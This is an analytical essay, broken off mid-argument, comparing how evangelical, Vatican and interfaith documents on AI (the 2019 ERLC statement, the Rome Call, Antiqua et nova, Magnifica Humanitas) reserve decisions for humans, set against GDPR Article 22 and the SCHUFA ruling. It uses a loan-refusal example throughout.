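# Advising and deciding in Catholic, evangelical and interfaith documents on AI

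## The documents and who stands behind them

Since 2019, Christian bodies have published formal statements on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that do work that has usually required human intelligence, such as diagnosing disease or translating a letter. These bodies welcome AI as an aid to human judgment but set limits on letting it decide. How strict the limits are depends on a statement's wording, and how much weight that wording carries depends on who wrote it and for whom.

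Four documents contain most of the relevant wording. American evangelicals published the first in April 2019. A Vatican academy signed the second with Microsoft, IBM and others in February 2020. Two Vatican departments issued the third in January 2025, and Pope Leo XIV released the fourth, an encyclical (a pope's formal teaching letter), in May 2026. Leaders of different religions also jointly signed several texts between 2023 and 2026.

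### The evangelical statement of 2019

Evangelicals are Protestants who treat the Bible as their final authority and stress personal conversion. Many in the United States belong to the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the country's largest Protestant denomination. Earls (2026) reports in *Southern Baptists see attendance and baptism gains amid membership declines* that the SBC had 12,331,954 members in 2025, down more than 3% in a year.

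Churches in the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) send delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting, where the messengers elect officers and vote on resolutions. No bishop or head office governs the congregations. Under Article IV of its constitution, the SBC "will never attempt to exercise any authority over any other Baptist body", including any local church.

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) is the Southern Baptist Convention's agency for moral questions and public policy. In *The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC's guide to AI for churches, RaShan Frost, the agency's director of research, describes its "ministry assignment" as serving churches and equipping them on ethical issues. Carpenter (2026) reported Evan Lenow's formal introduction as the agency's new president in *Lenow introduced during ERLC annual meeting report*. Baptist Press' *Better Together* (2026) reports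 that Lenow had heard calls from some Southern Baptists in recent years to abolish or defund the agency.

The agency unveiled *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington on April 11, 2019. It was a project of the agency's Research Institute, as Strode (2019) noted in *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, and Jason Thacker, then the ERLC's creative director, led the work. The text is short, at about 1,800 words, and consists of a preamble and twelve articles on subjects such as medicine, work, privacy and war. Each article pairs an affirmation with a denial and then lists Bible passages.

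The signers wanted first "to equip the church". They also hoped to join a wider public conversation, though on modest terms. Some critics found the text too narrow in its theology, and Thacker replied in the ERLC's *Nine months later* that this was intentional: "we were not claiming to speak for all evangelicals". Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), published on the day of the launch, reported that David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, thought the statement strong in theology and theory but weaker on the practical problems of new technology.

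Christianity Today counted about 65 initial endorsers, and Strode, writing later that month, counted nearly 70. A copy of the ERLC's *Evangelical Statement of Principles* with the names attached lists 68. They include J.D. Greear, then president of the SBC, its first vice president, AB Vines, and the president of its Executive Committee, Ronnie Floyd. Three earlier SBC presidents also signed: Johnny Hunt, Fred Luter and James Merritt. Other signers were well-known evangelicals from outside the SBC's institutions, including the theologians Michael Horton and Richard Mouw, Jim Daly of Focus on the Family, and Mark Galli, then editor of Christianity Today. Roughly thirty of the 68 taught at or led colleges and seminaries, fourteen were pastors, and six worked for the ERLC. Only Tripp Parker of Amazon listed a technology company as an employer. Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical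 Coalition signed in 2019 and later signed a joint Christian and Jewish statement in Rome, as Christian Daily reported in *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

None of these signatures commits an institution. A note above the names explains that titles and employers serve only to identify the signers, so Parker did not sign for Amazon and Greear did not sign for the SBC. No congregation voted on the text.

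In June 2023, messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention in New Orleans adopted *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a resolution that cites the 2019 statement with approval. But the Convention describes its resolutions as "non-binding expressions of the Convention's collective opinion", so a vote on the 2019 statement itself would not have changed much. The Baptist leader J. Robert White, quoted by The Gospel Coalition, says that no statement from outside a local church is that church's policy unless the congregation decides to affirm it. The 2019 statement has less formal standing than a resolution, so a Southern Baptist pastor can disagree with every article of it without breaking any rule.

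The statement relies on the reputation of its signers and the strength of its argument from Scripture. By the signers' own standards, the argument matters far more, because they believe the Bible is without error and make no such claim for themselves.

### The Rome Call of 2020

The Pontifical Academy for Life is a body of scholars that advises the pope, mainly on questions of medicine and bioethics. On February 28, 2020, it joined two companies, a United Nations agency and a government in signing the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). According to Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), the first signatories were:

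- Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president of the Academy, which sponsored the initiative
- Brad Smith, president of Microsoft
- John Kelly III, executive vice president of IBM
- Qu Dongyu, director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization
- Paola Pisano, for the Italian government

David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, attended the ceremony, but the organizers do not list Sassoli as a signatory.

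Pope Francis is not on the list either. Paglia read out a speech that Francis had prepared, and Vatican News' *PAV marks first anniversary of "Rome Call AI" document* (2021) describes the Call as having the pope's endorsement, though endorsing a text is a much smaller act than issuing one. Three days before the signing, Paglia told reporters that the Call was "not an official text of the Academy but rather a document of shared commitments", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020).

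The Rome Call for AI Ethics is the shortest of the four documents, at about 1,600 words. It has three parts, on ethics, education and rights, and ends with six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Its sponsors wrote it for companies, governments, international organizations and researchers, and hoped that more of them would sign. Many have, including Salesforce and, in June 2025, Qualcomm. Leaders from other world religions joined at a meeting in Hiroshima in July 2024.

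It is a little unclear how firmly the signatories have bound themselves. In the 2020 text, the sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles. On the campaign's website, in Rome Call's *The call*, the signatories "commit to follow and comply with" them, which is much stronger. The text of the Call provides for no inspection or penalty, so under either phrase the commitment is a public promise, and a company that broke it would risk embarrassment. Since the Call is not Church teaching, it puts no duty on Catholics as Catholics.

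Another reason to read the document with care is that Microsoft, a UN agency and a Catholic archbishop all had to be willing to sign it. It records what they could agree on in public, and the Academy's own view of AI may go well beyond that.

### A doctrinal note and an encyclical

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* belongs to the Church in a way the Rome Call does not. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, two of the departments that help the pope govern, issued it on January 28, 2025. The Latin title means "ancient and new" and alludes to a verse about wisdom in the Gospel of Matthew. Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, who head the two dicasteries, signed it along with the dicasteries' secretaries.

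The note has 117 numbered paragraphs and more than 200 footnotes. The departments first distinguish human intelligence from what engineers call intelligence, then set out the Christian understanding of the human mind and offer guidelines for fields such as education, healthcare and war. They wrote especially for people who hand on the faith, including parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. They also hoped to reach anyone who thinks technology should serve the human person and the common good.

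Francis "approved this Note and ordered its publication" at an audience on January 14, 2025, according to the formula just above the signatures. This approval puts the pope's authority behind the note, but the text remains the work of the two departments. Catholics owe it serious respect as official teaching, though less than they owe a document in the pope's own name.

Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII promulgated *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on labor and capital that began modern Catholic social teaching. The choice of date places AI beside industrial labor as a social question for the whole Church. The Vatican published the encyclical on May 25. LaPresse (2026) counted five chapters and 245 numbered points, and Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026)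 gives its length as 42,000 words. Villanova summarizes its subject as how society as a whole can preserve human virtues while technology changes quickly. That subject also concerns people who aren't Catholic, and popes since John XXIII have often addressed their social encyclicals to all people of good will.

An encyclical ranks near the top of a pope's ordinary teaching. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, asked Catholics to give such teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will even when the pope does not claim to speak infallibly. In an encyclical, a pope asks for firmer assent when he restates settled doctrine on human dignity than when he judges that a certain kind of regulation would work well. Where the encyclical and the 2025 note differ, a Catholic has good reason to follow the encyclical, which is both later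 and higher in rank.

Neither text is a law, since popes normally legislate through other kinds of document. A Catholic hospital that ignored both would be at odds with Church teaching, but that alone would not break Church law. The texts have no claim on a Baptist or an atheist beyond the quality of their reasons.

The same sentence, such as "a human being must make this decision", would have a different status in each document. In the evangelical document, it would be the considered opinion of its 68 signers. In the Rome Call, it would be a promise by the organizations that signed. In the note, it would be official guidance approved by a pope, and in the encyclical, the pope's own teaching.

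A document's length also affects what can be inferred when it omits a subject. The encyclical, at 42,000 words on AI and the human person, is about 26 times as long as the Rome Call. If the Call omits a subject, its sponsors may have had no room for it or no agreement on it. Lack of space is a less likely explanation for an omission from the encyclical, though such an omission still does not amount to permission.

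### The image of God

The Christian texts rest on a belief from the first chapter of Genesis, where God creates human beings in his own image and gives them charge of the other creatures. Christians have drawn two main conclusions from it. The first is that every person has a dignity that comes from God and cannot be earned or lost through performance. The ERLC's guide therefore holds that human value does not depend on what people do or contribute to society. The second is that God has made human beings stewards, who must look after the world and answer to him for how they do it. The Vatican departments base this on the command in Genesis to "till" and "keep" the earth, and they count science and technology as part of that work.

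Catholics and evangelicals explain the image of God somewhat differently. The Vatican departments treat intelligence as an essential aspect of it, so they need to show that human intelligence, which belongs to a whole person with a body and relationships, differs from what a machine has. In their 2023 resolution, the Southern Baptist Convention's messengers object to defining humanity by its capacities at all and define it instead by the status God has given it. Technical progress threatens the Baptist argument less, because a machine that outperformed people at everything would be no closer to having that status. Both groups conclude that people made AI and remain answerable for it.

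The Rome Call is the exception because it mentions neither God nor the image of God. Its sponsors took their account of dignity from the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and quoted its first article, on the freedom and equality of all human beings. A government or a software company can therefore sign the Call without taking a position on whether humans are made in God's image.

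Christians who agree that people are made in the image of God, and that a machine is therefore not a person, could still disagree about whether a hospital's software may turn a patient away before any doctor has looked at the case. According to the Holy See Press Office, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and member of the Academy, asked at the press conference of February 2020 what certainties people should have before they "let the machine choose who should be treated and how". The religious documents can be tested in the same way, by asking who or what settles the case for each kind of decision.

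## How advice differs from a decision

People tend to use "AI decision-making" for several ways that software can affect a patient or a borrower. They differ in how much a person still has to do before the output affects anyone.

### From information to a binding output

A bank that uses software to assess loan applications can give it four levels of influence over a decision. The software can supply information, such as that an applicant already spends 45% of income on debt, without proposing an outcome. It can recommend a refusal, which has no effect until an employee adopts it. It can make refusal the default, so that the refusal goes out at five o'clock unless somebody objects first. Or its output can be binding, which means it takes effect on the applicant without any further human decision in that case.

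The default is the hardest of these to classify. When an employee opens the file and lets the refusal stand, a person has decided, but if nobody opens it, the refusal goes out anyway and is a binding output for that applicant. A bank that runs on defaults therefore produces a mixture of human decisions and binding outputs, and the proportions depend on how many files its staff open.

These steps describe procedure, but the software's actual influence can be quite different. A number alone can settle a case if every lender treats it as the answer, while staff who distrust their software may ignore even a firm recommendation. A recommendation is binding in practice when the person in charge almost always follows it without independent review.

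### Four powers that can come apart

The phrase "a human stays in control" can refer to any of four powers, and an institution can keep some of them while handing over others.

Settling the case means deciding the outcome for this applicant, while setting the rule means choosing the standard for all applicants, for instance that the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 8%. People can set the rule and leave every case to a machine, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit and a camera issues the fines. A bank may instead let software work out the cut-off from ten years of repayment records and have its officers apply it, so that people settle each case under a rule that nobody at the bank chose.

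Responsibility means having to answer for an outcome, morally or legally. A person can be responsible for a decision without having made it, as bank directors are for thousands of loans they have never seen. Humans can therefore "remain responsible" even when a system makes the decisions. A bank can delegate, which means giving a system the power to settle a kind of case, and still name a manager who answers for every result. Responsibility itself is much harder to hand over, because software has no money to pay damages and cannot be fired.

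The last power is reversal. An override lets someone in charge at the institution stop or reverse an output, while an appeal gives the affected person the right to have a human reconsider the outcome. An override works only if somebody inside the bank notices a mistake, and an appeal works only if the applicant knows enough to complain. Even a successful appeal may come too late if the bank takes three weeks to grant the loan and the house has gone to another buyer by then.

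Human oversight, a common phrase in policy documents, is a person's power to monitor a system and correct it. The person does not have to decide each case. A supervisor at a bank who reads a weekly error report and can switch the system off oversees all of its loan refusals, but may not have decided any of them.

### One bank, three arrangements

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 loan applications and its system marks 100 of them for refusal. In the first arrangement, a loan officer reviews the 100 and reverses 30. In the second, an officer reviews them and reverses none. In the third, the system sends the refusals without an officer's review.

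| | Officer reverses 30 | Officer reverses none | No officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that stand | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Who settles the 100 marked cases | The officer | The officer on paper, perhaps the system in fact | The system |
| Who sets the rule | The bank | The bank | The bank |
| Who answers for the result | The bank and the officer | The bank and the officer | The bank |
| Who can stop a refusal before it goes out | The officer | The officer | Nobody |

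The same 100 people go without a loan under the second and third arrangements. Under the second, the bank could truthfully advertise that a human decides every refusal. Whether that human decision is worth anything depends on what the officer does with the files, and the number of reversals is only weak evidence of what the officer does.

If an officer reverses none of a system's first 100 refusals, that is only weak evidence that the officer is missing mistakes. Suppose one in every hundred refusals is a mistake, mistakes occur independently, and a careful officer would catch them all. The chance that a batch of 100 contains no mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a careful officer would quite often find nothing to reverse. Over 1,000 refusals, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, and an officer who has reversed none of them is almost certainly not catching mistakes. The evidence builds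 up faster with a worse system. If five in every hundred refusals are mistakes, the chance that the first 100 contain none is only about 0.6%.

The bank could find out more directly by adding ten files with planted errors, such as an income with a zero missing. An officer who catches nine of them has probably been reviewing the real files too and agreeing with the system, but one who catches none has been signing without checking, which makes the system's recommendations binding in practice.

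Thirty reversals are better evidence that a person is deciding, but they don't show that the person decides well. The officer may be correcting errors or favoring applicants from certain neighborhoods. Whether the officer or the system settles the case is a separate question from which is more accurate, so someone could believe that the system makes fewer mistakes and still hold that a person ought to decide.

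If the officer looks only at proposed refusals, the system alone approves the 900 applications it did not mark. Its output is therefore binding for nine applicants in ten, even in the first arrangement. Few of them will complain, but a loan that someone cannot afford to repay may do more harm than a refusal.

### What European law counts as a decision

European data protection law is a useful secular comparison because judges have had to say when a machine's output counts as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An explanatory recital in the regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically, which is almost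 the same as the case of the bank with no officer.

The right has three exceptions. An institution may automate the decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the institution must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorizes the automation, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

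So European law does allow binding outputs, but it mainly requires that people be able to appeal them. Suppose the bank with no officer qualifies for an exception, and 20 of its 100 refused applicants ask for a human review (again an invented number). A person then reconsiders those 20 cases, and the bank may legally let the other 80 refusals stand without anyone there having looked at them.

The harder case is a human who signs whatever the machine produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for all member states, dealt with a version of this in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders.

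A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg.

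Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. No one disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, but the CJEU had to settle whether a score that one company sends to another is a decision. It held that the score is a decision when it "plays a determining role" in whether the bank grants credit. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

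The judges' practical concern was that the applicant could be left without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it. The judges saw a gap in legal protection and a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them. They also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

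In the terms used above, SCHUFA described its score as information, and the judges treated it as a decision because of what lenders did with it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, noted that this was the less obvious part of the case and that the judges resolved it using the Wiesbaden court's account of how strongly lenders rely on the score. If lenders often disregarded the same score, it might therefore count only as information. The judgment gives no percentage at which information becomes a decision, but an officer who follows the system in 70 cases out of 100 is some way short of "almost all".

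The officer who reverses none is a more borderline case. The ruling does not strictly cover that bank, because the judges considered a chain of three parties and the invented bank scores its own applicants. The dispute there would be over the word "solely". Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, this would put the bank outside the article if an officer signed each refusal. SCHUFA makes that reading hard to defend, because the judges looked past the bank's formal role to what actually produced the refusal.

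British law now addresses the point directly. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. The version in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* includes a test of "meaningful human involvement", and whoever applies it must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, as a credit score does. A signature alone would probably fail this test, though "meaningful" is open to interpretation.

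According to PwC Legal, SCHUFA has since introduced a new scoring model and a free account where consumers can see their data and score at any time. This makes an appeal easier to prepare but does not restore human involvement in the original decision.

### Whether Article 22 has changed

As of late October 2026, the EU was still negotiating an amendment to Article 22. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of revisions to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, says it would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The amendment would also loosen the test of necessity, so that a bank could call an automated refusal necessary for a contract even where an employee could have made the same decision. The bank with no officer could then defend itself much more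 easily.

National governments have resisted part of this. Their first draft appeared to drop the change to the article's basic structure, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but a later draft still contained the looser necessity test. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report from two committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee text had proposed, as MLex reported in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

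The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, stressed that this position was not yet law because Parliament still had to adopt its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament to do so in February and talks between the institutions to follow. Until those talks finish, the 2016 wording and the SCHUFA ruling remain the standard.

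### Four questions for every text

These steps and the division into four powers are this reference's own, and none of the religious documents sets them out. The documents were written for other purposes and use their own terms, such as the contrast between choosing and deciding in the Vatican's 2025 note. A common scheme is still necessary because two texts can both call for "human control" but use the phrase for different powers.

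The comparison puts four questions to each text:

1. Which decisions does it reserve, in the sense of saying that a human being must make them?
2. On what ground?
3. What must the human do?
4. What does it leave unsaid?

Article 22 of the GDPR reserves decisions with legal or similarly significant effects for humans, with three exceptions. The CJEU explained this rule by the risk that automated processing poses to people's rights, including through discrimination. That reason weakens if systems become more accurate and less biased. A reason based on what a human being is, or on what a person owes to God, would not weaken in the same way, so two texts that reserve the same decision for humans today could disagree about it as the technology improves.

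The article is fairly precise about what the human must do on appeal, requiring human intervention for those who ask for it under the contract and consent exceptions. It is vague about everything earlier. It does not specify how closely an officer must read a file before a refusal stops being "solely" automated, so it does not settle the case of the officer who reverses no refusals.

The fourth question needs the most care, because readers can easily fill a gap in a text with what they expect a church to think. A text that says "humans must remain responsible" assigns one of the four powers. It may imply something about the others, particularly if it also explains why responsibility matters, but it doesn't specify who decides the case, who sets the rule or whether anyone can reverse the result.

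## The Rome Call requires responsibility but reserves no decision

The Rome Call, the Pontifical Academy for Life's 2020 text, does not name any decision that a human being must make. The word "decision" appears in it only four times, counting compounds. Three of these are in one paragraph about explaining what algorithms do. The fourth is in "political decision-makers", the only people the document describes as deciding anything.

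### What the sponsors wrote about decisions

The Rome Call asks whether new kinds of automation require "stronger responsibilities". It says it will be essential to consider some form of "duty of explanation", so that people can understand an AI system's criteria, purpose and objectives. It then states more firmly that systems must be able to give individuals information on the logic behind "the algorithms used to make decisions". It says this will make "the computer-aided decision-making process more valid".

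Within three sentences, the Rome Call describes who decides in three different ways. It first mentions "algorithmic agents" with decision-making criteria, which suggests that software settles cases. "Algorithms used to make decisions" could describe a loan officer who consults a score or a bank that lets software send out refusals. "Computer-aided" implies that the computer is helping a person. The sponsors probably weren't thinking about who settles the case.

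The phrase "more valid" implies that the sponsors assumed decisions involving algorithms can be legitimate, since a process can become more valid only if it already has some validity. They offered explanation as a way to improve such decisions but did not specify how much is enough. "Valid" might instead mean sound in method, but neither meaning requires a person to have settled the case.

An explanation can help an applicant who learns that the bank's software counted a debt she had already repaid, because she then knows what to complain about. But the proposed duty to explain does not include an appeal. RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020) describes a phone app in Hangzhou, China, that used coronavirus screening results and reportedly movement data to determine whether someone could enter the subway. The app seemed to offer no opportunity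 for appeal. If it had explained to a passenger that she was refused entry because her phone had been in a district with an outbreak on Tuesday, it would have satisfied a duty of explanation. But if her brother had borrowed the phone that day, she would still have been unable to enter the subway.

### Two versions of the six principles

The Rome Call website has a shorter version of the six principles, and some of the differences from the 2020 text are substantial.

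| Principle | 2020 text | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | AI systems must be understandable to all |
| Inclusion | Developers must consider everyone's needs, so that all can benefit and develop | Systems must not discriminate, because every human being has equal dignity |
| Responsibility (website: "Accountability") | Those who design and deploy AI must proceed with responsibility and transparency | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
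| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | Systems must not follow or create biases |
| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy |

The third row matters most for who decides. In the 2020 version, the sponsors told designers and deployers how to behave, but people can behave well and still leave nobody to answer for a bad result. Even if a software company builds a credit model carefully and a bank deploys it carefully, the model might refuse someone who could easily repay. Each firm could then point to the other, much as SCHUFA pointed to its clients. Under the website wording, someone has to take responsibility for the refusal.

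The website wording is less specific about who that someone is. It could be the developer, the bank or a manager who has never opened a file. It also describes the machine as acting and a person as responsible for what it did, roughly as the law holds a dog's owner responsible for a bite the owner didn't choose.

The bank with no officer could therefore comply with both versions. It would have to test its software for bias, publish its method and name a director to answer for the refusals. No person would have decided any of the 100 cases, and neither version requires the bank to offer an override or an appeal.

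The website wording probably summarizes the 2020 principle rather than replacing it. The RenAIssance Foundation, which promotes the Call and shares an address with the Pontifical Academy for Life, prints both in the same brochure.

In *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, his address for the signing, Pope Francis (2020) warned that trusting "the moral sense of researchers and developers" was not enough. He called for intermediate social bodies to express the ethical views of users and educators. Neither version of the Rome Call includes this proposal, and the 2020 responsibility principle is addressed only to the people who design and deploy AI.

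### A stricter reading

The Call's introduction could support the view that it reserves more than this. The sponsors want people "supported rather than gradually replaced" by machines, which can act as if they reasoned but are "in no way human". They also want to expand freedoms that "algorithmic conditioning" could threaten. Software that refuses a loan by itself has replaced an officer's judgment, and the phrase "in no way human" suggests why that might be wrong. Paglia's (2020) speech in *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life* also fits this reading. He asked how to avoid an "algo-cracy", meaning control by algorithms, and wanted a society in which man is "the master and not a slave".

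This reading probably captures what some of the sponsors feared, but the wording only weakly supports it. The phrase "supported rather than gradually replaced" applies to "human beings and nature", and nature does not make decisions about loans. Elsewhere the sponsors describe replacement differently. In the Rome Call's press release about the signing, they worry that technology will replace human genius and creativity. On the website they worry about jobs, and signatories ask for AI that does not have profit or replacing workers "as its sole goal". That condition is easy to meet, since a system designed both to replace workers and to speed up loans would satisfy it.

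Keeping people in their jobs is also different from letting them make the decisions. A bank could automate every refusal and move its loan officers to the branch counter, or it could dismiss half of them and have the rest decide every case.

"Algorithmic conditioning" seems to mean influence on how people think. A few lines earlier the sponsors mention effects on "mental and interpersonal habits", and Francis warned in the same address that algorithms extract data that others can use to control such habits. The phrase applies better to a loan officer who has followed the system for so long that he no longer reads the files than to an applicant whom the system turns down, since the rejection doesn't condition her. If the phrase limits anything, it limits recommendations that are binding in practice, though the sponsors don't make this a rule.

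Benanti's remarks at the press conference before the signing also count against the stricter reading. According to the Holy See Press Office, he too wanted machines to support people "without ever taking the place of the human being". To achieve this, he proposed expressing ethical values in numbers that an algorithm can work with, which he called "algorithm-ethics" and the sponsors call "algor-ethics". Paglia similarly argued that ethics has to be considered at the design stage, because appeals to principle once a product exists are "almost useless". Designers who follow this advice can try to make a machine decide well without asking whether it should decide at all.

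Renzo Pegoraro, then chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, and Elisabetta Curzel of the RenAIssance Foundation's press office took a similar position in a 2023 article. They described algor-ethics as a source of guidance rather than "an instrument of restraint". They wrote that people should keep human dignity central even when decision-making is "automatic and delegated to AI", which suggests they expected such delegation. They mentioned a right to challenge data-driven decisions before a human expert, but they quoted it from another scholar and did not include it among the Call's principles.

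Pegoraro has since become the Academy's president, and a recent headline on the Rome Call home page gives his view that AI "cannot decide on its own what is right and human". This is firmer than anything in the 2020 text, but it reserves only the setting of moral standards for people. A bank could agree with it and still have software apply a rule that its directors set.

### Whether a short text could have done more

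One can reasonably defend the sponsors for not reserving any decisions. They needed a short text that very different organizations would sign, and a list covering medicine, credit, policing and farming would have been long and would have dated quickly. A software company also has limited control over its customers. Kahn (2020), in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, noted that neither Microsoft nor IBM had said whether it would police the applications that customers run on its cloud services. Microsoft can make a credit model easier to explain, but it would struggle to promise that a bank using the model has an officer read every file.

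This excuses the lack of a list, but the Call could have stated a principle in one sentence. It mentions sustainable food systems, remote work for people with limited mobility and offline services for the elderly. In 2023 Francis used just one sentence to reject leaving asylum decisions to an algorithm (Holy See Press Office, 2023). The idea was already available in 2020, when the bioengineer Maria Chiara Carrozza, at the same press conference as Benanti, called medicine "a human prerogative" and said that significant human intervention was necessary.

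It was also a common idea in other statements about AI. In January 2020, a month before the signing, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other groups. They found eight recurring themes. One was "human control of technology", which requires that important decisions remain subject to human review, and it appeared in 69% of the documents, or about 25 of them. The other seven were:

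- privacy
- accountability
- safety and security
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- professional responsibility
- promotion of human values

The Rome Call touches on all seven of these in its principles or introduction. Of the eight themes, only human control has no clear counterpart among the Call's six principles.

About eleven of the 36 documents that Fjeld and colleagues reviewed also left out human control, so the Rome Call's omission was not unusual. Including it would not necessarily have reserved any decision for people, because human review can mean an appeal after a machine has settled the case. But Fjeld and colleagues treated accountability and human control as separate themes, and anyone who knew the field in early 2020 could have seen that asking for accountability did not secure human control.

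Part of the explanation may be that the Call stayed close to principles its corporate signatories had already accepted. Microsoft had published six in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They match the Rome Call's six almost one for one. The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) pointed out the general overlap within days of the signing. Many such lists looked alike by then, so the overlap does not show that Microsoft wrote the Call's list, but the company could sign without accepting any new principle.

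### Early criticism and the sponsors' reply

Most of the criticism in 2020 was about vagueness and enforcement. On the day of the signing, Kahn expected that critics might call the text vague, impractical and lacking in enforcement mechanisms. He noted that researchers disagree about how to measure reliability, and that the sponsors had not specified whether a system must be explainable to its creators, its users or the people it affects. The sponsors have partly answered the last point, since the paragraph on a duty of explanation mentions "individuals" and the website now includes the words "to all".

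The Next Web objected that the sponsors encouraged new regulation but proposed no mechanism for it and placed no restriction on facial recognition. It linked the Call to "ethics washing", the charge that companies make public promises to ward off regulation. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute argued in Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) that technology companies need binding, detailed policies, and that "specificity is critical" for dealing with the harms. The analyst Mike Gualtieri told TechTarget that the goals were "an impossible dream" because technology has limits and cultures define terms such as privacy and bias differently.

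Critics had made these complaints before. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) counted at least 84 initiatives behind high-level statements on AI ethics and compared their principles with those of medical ethics. Medicine has common aims, a duty to the patient, long-established professional norms, proven ways to put principles into practice and strong accountability mechanisms. AI development lacks all of these, so Mittelstadt doubted that principles would work as well there. The comparison is awkward for the Academy, whose main field is bioethics.

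A spokesperson for the Academy told Axios that the Rome Call was a "first step toward awareness and engagement", and Paglia said that signing would have costs for companies. Cory Andrew Labrecque, a member of the Academy, wrote in AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics* that the principles still needed elaborating, especially where they seem to hinder innovation and productivity. The sponsors have since added signatories and an addendum on generative AI, which Benanti presented in Hiroshima, according to the Holy See Press Office (2024).

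The Rome Call also requires more of organizations that join. Under its *Join Us* page, endorsers must make concrete commitments to apply the principles and report on what they have done. This partly answers the charge that signing means nothing, but the organizations report on themselves, and the page mentions no inspection or penalty. Turning the principles into working designs has also been slow, and *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) still describes it as a significant challenge.

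The critics were right about enforcement, but enforcement alone would not have put a person in charge of any case. At the bank that has no officer, an inspector with full powers could test the model for bias, demand an explanation of its refusals and ask which director answers for them. If all of that was in order, the inspector could not use the six principles to make the bank put a person on the cases, though the principles do not endorse the bank's arrangement just because they have no rule against it.

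Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, raised the concern in Axios that people who delegate decisions to automated systems could become less skilled at making them. This concern comes closer to the question of who should decide, and it would remain even if the software were fair, reliable and easy to explain. The sponsors of the Rome Call did not take it up.

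## Why Antiqua et Nova says machines choose but do not decide

The Rome Call asks people to act responsibly with AI but gives no argument for why a machine cannot be responsible itself. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* argues that a machine cannot decide in the moral sense, which means freely settling on an act and taking responsibility for the consequences. A person therefore has to answer for what the machine does.

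### The argument in paragraphs 39 and 44 to 46

The departments never number the steps of their argument, but in order they are roughly these:

1. Only a moral agent can be morally responsible, and a moral agent is someone who "exercises freedom in his or her decisions and accepts their consequences".
2. A moral agent also has a conscience, enough self-awareness to hear and follow it, and the prudence to find what good is possible in a situation.
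3. Between a human and a machine, only the human has these.
4. A machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either defined criteria or statistics.
5. Moral responsibility for what AI does therefore stays with people, and it must be possible to identify which people.

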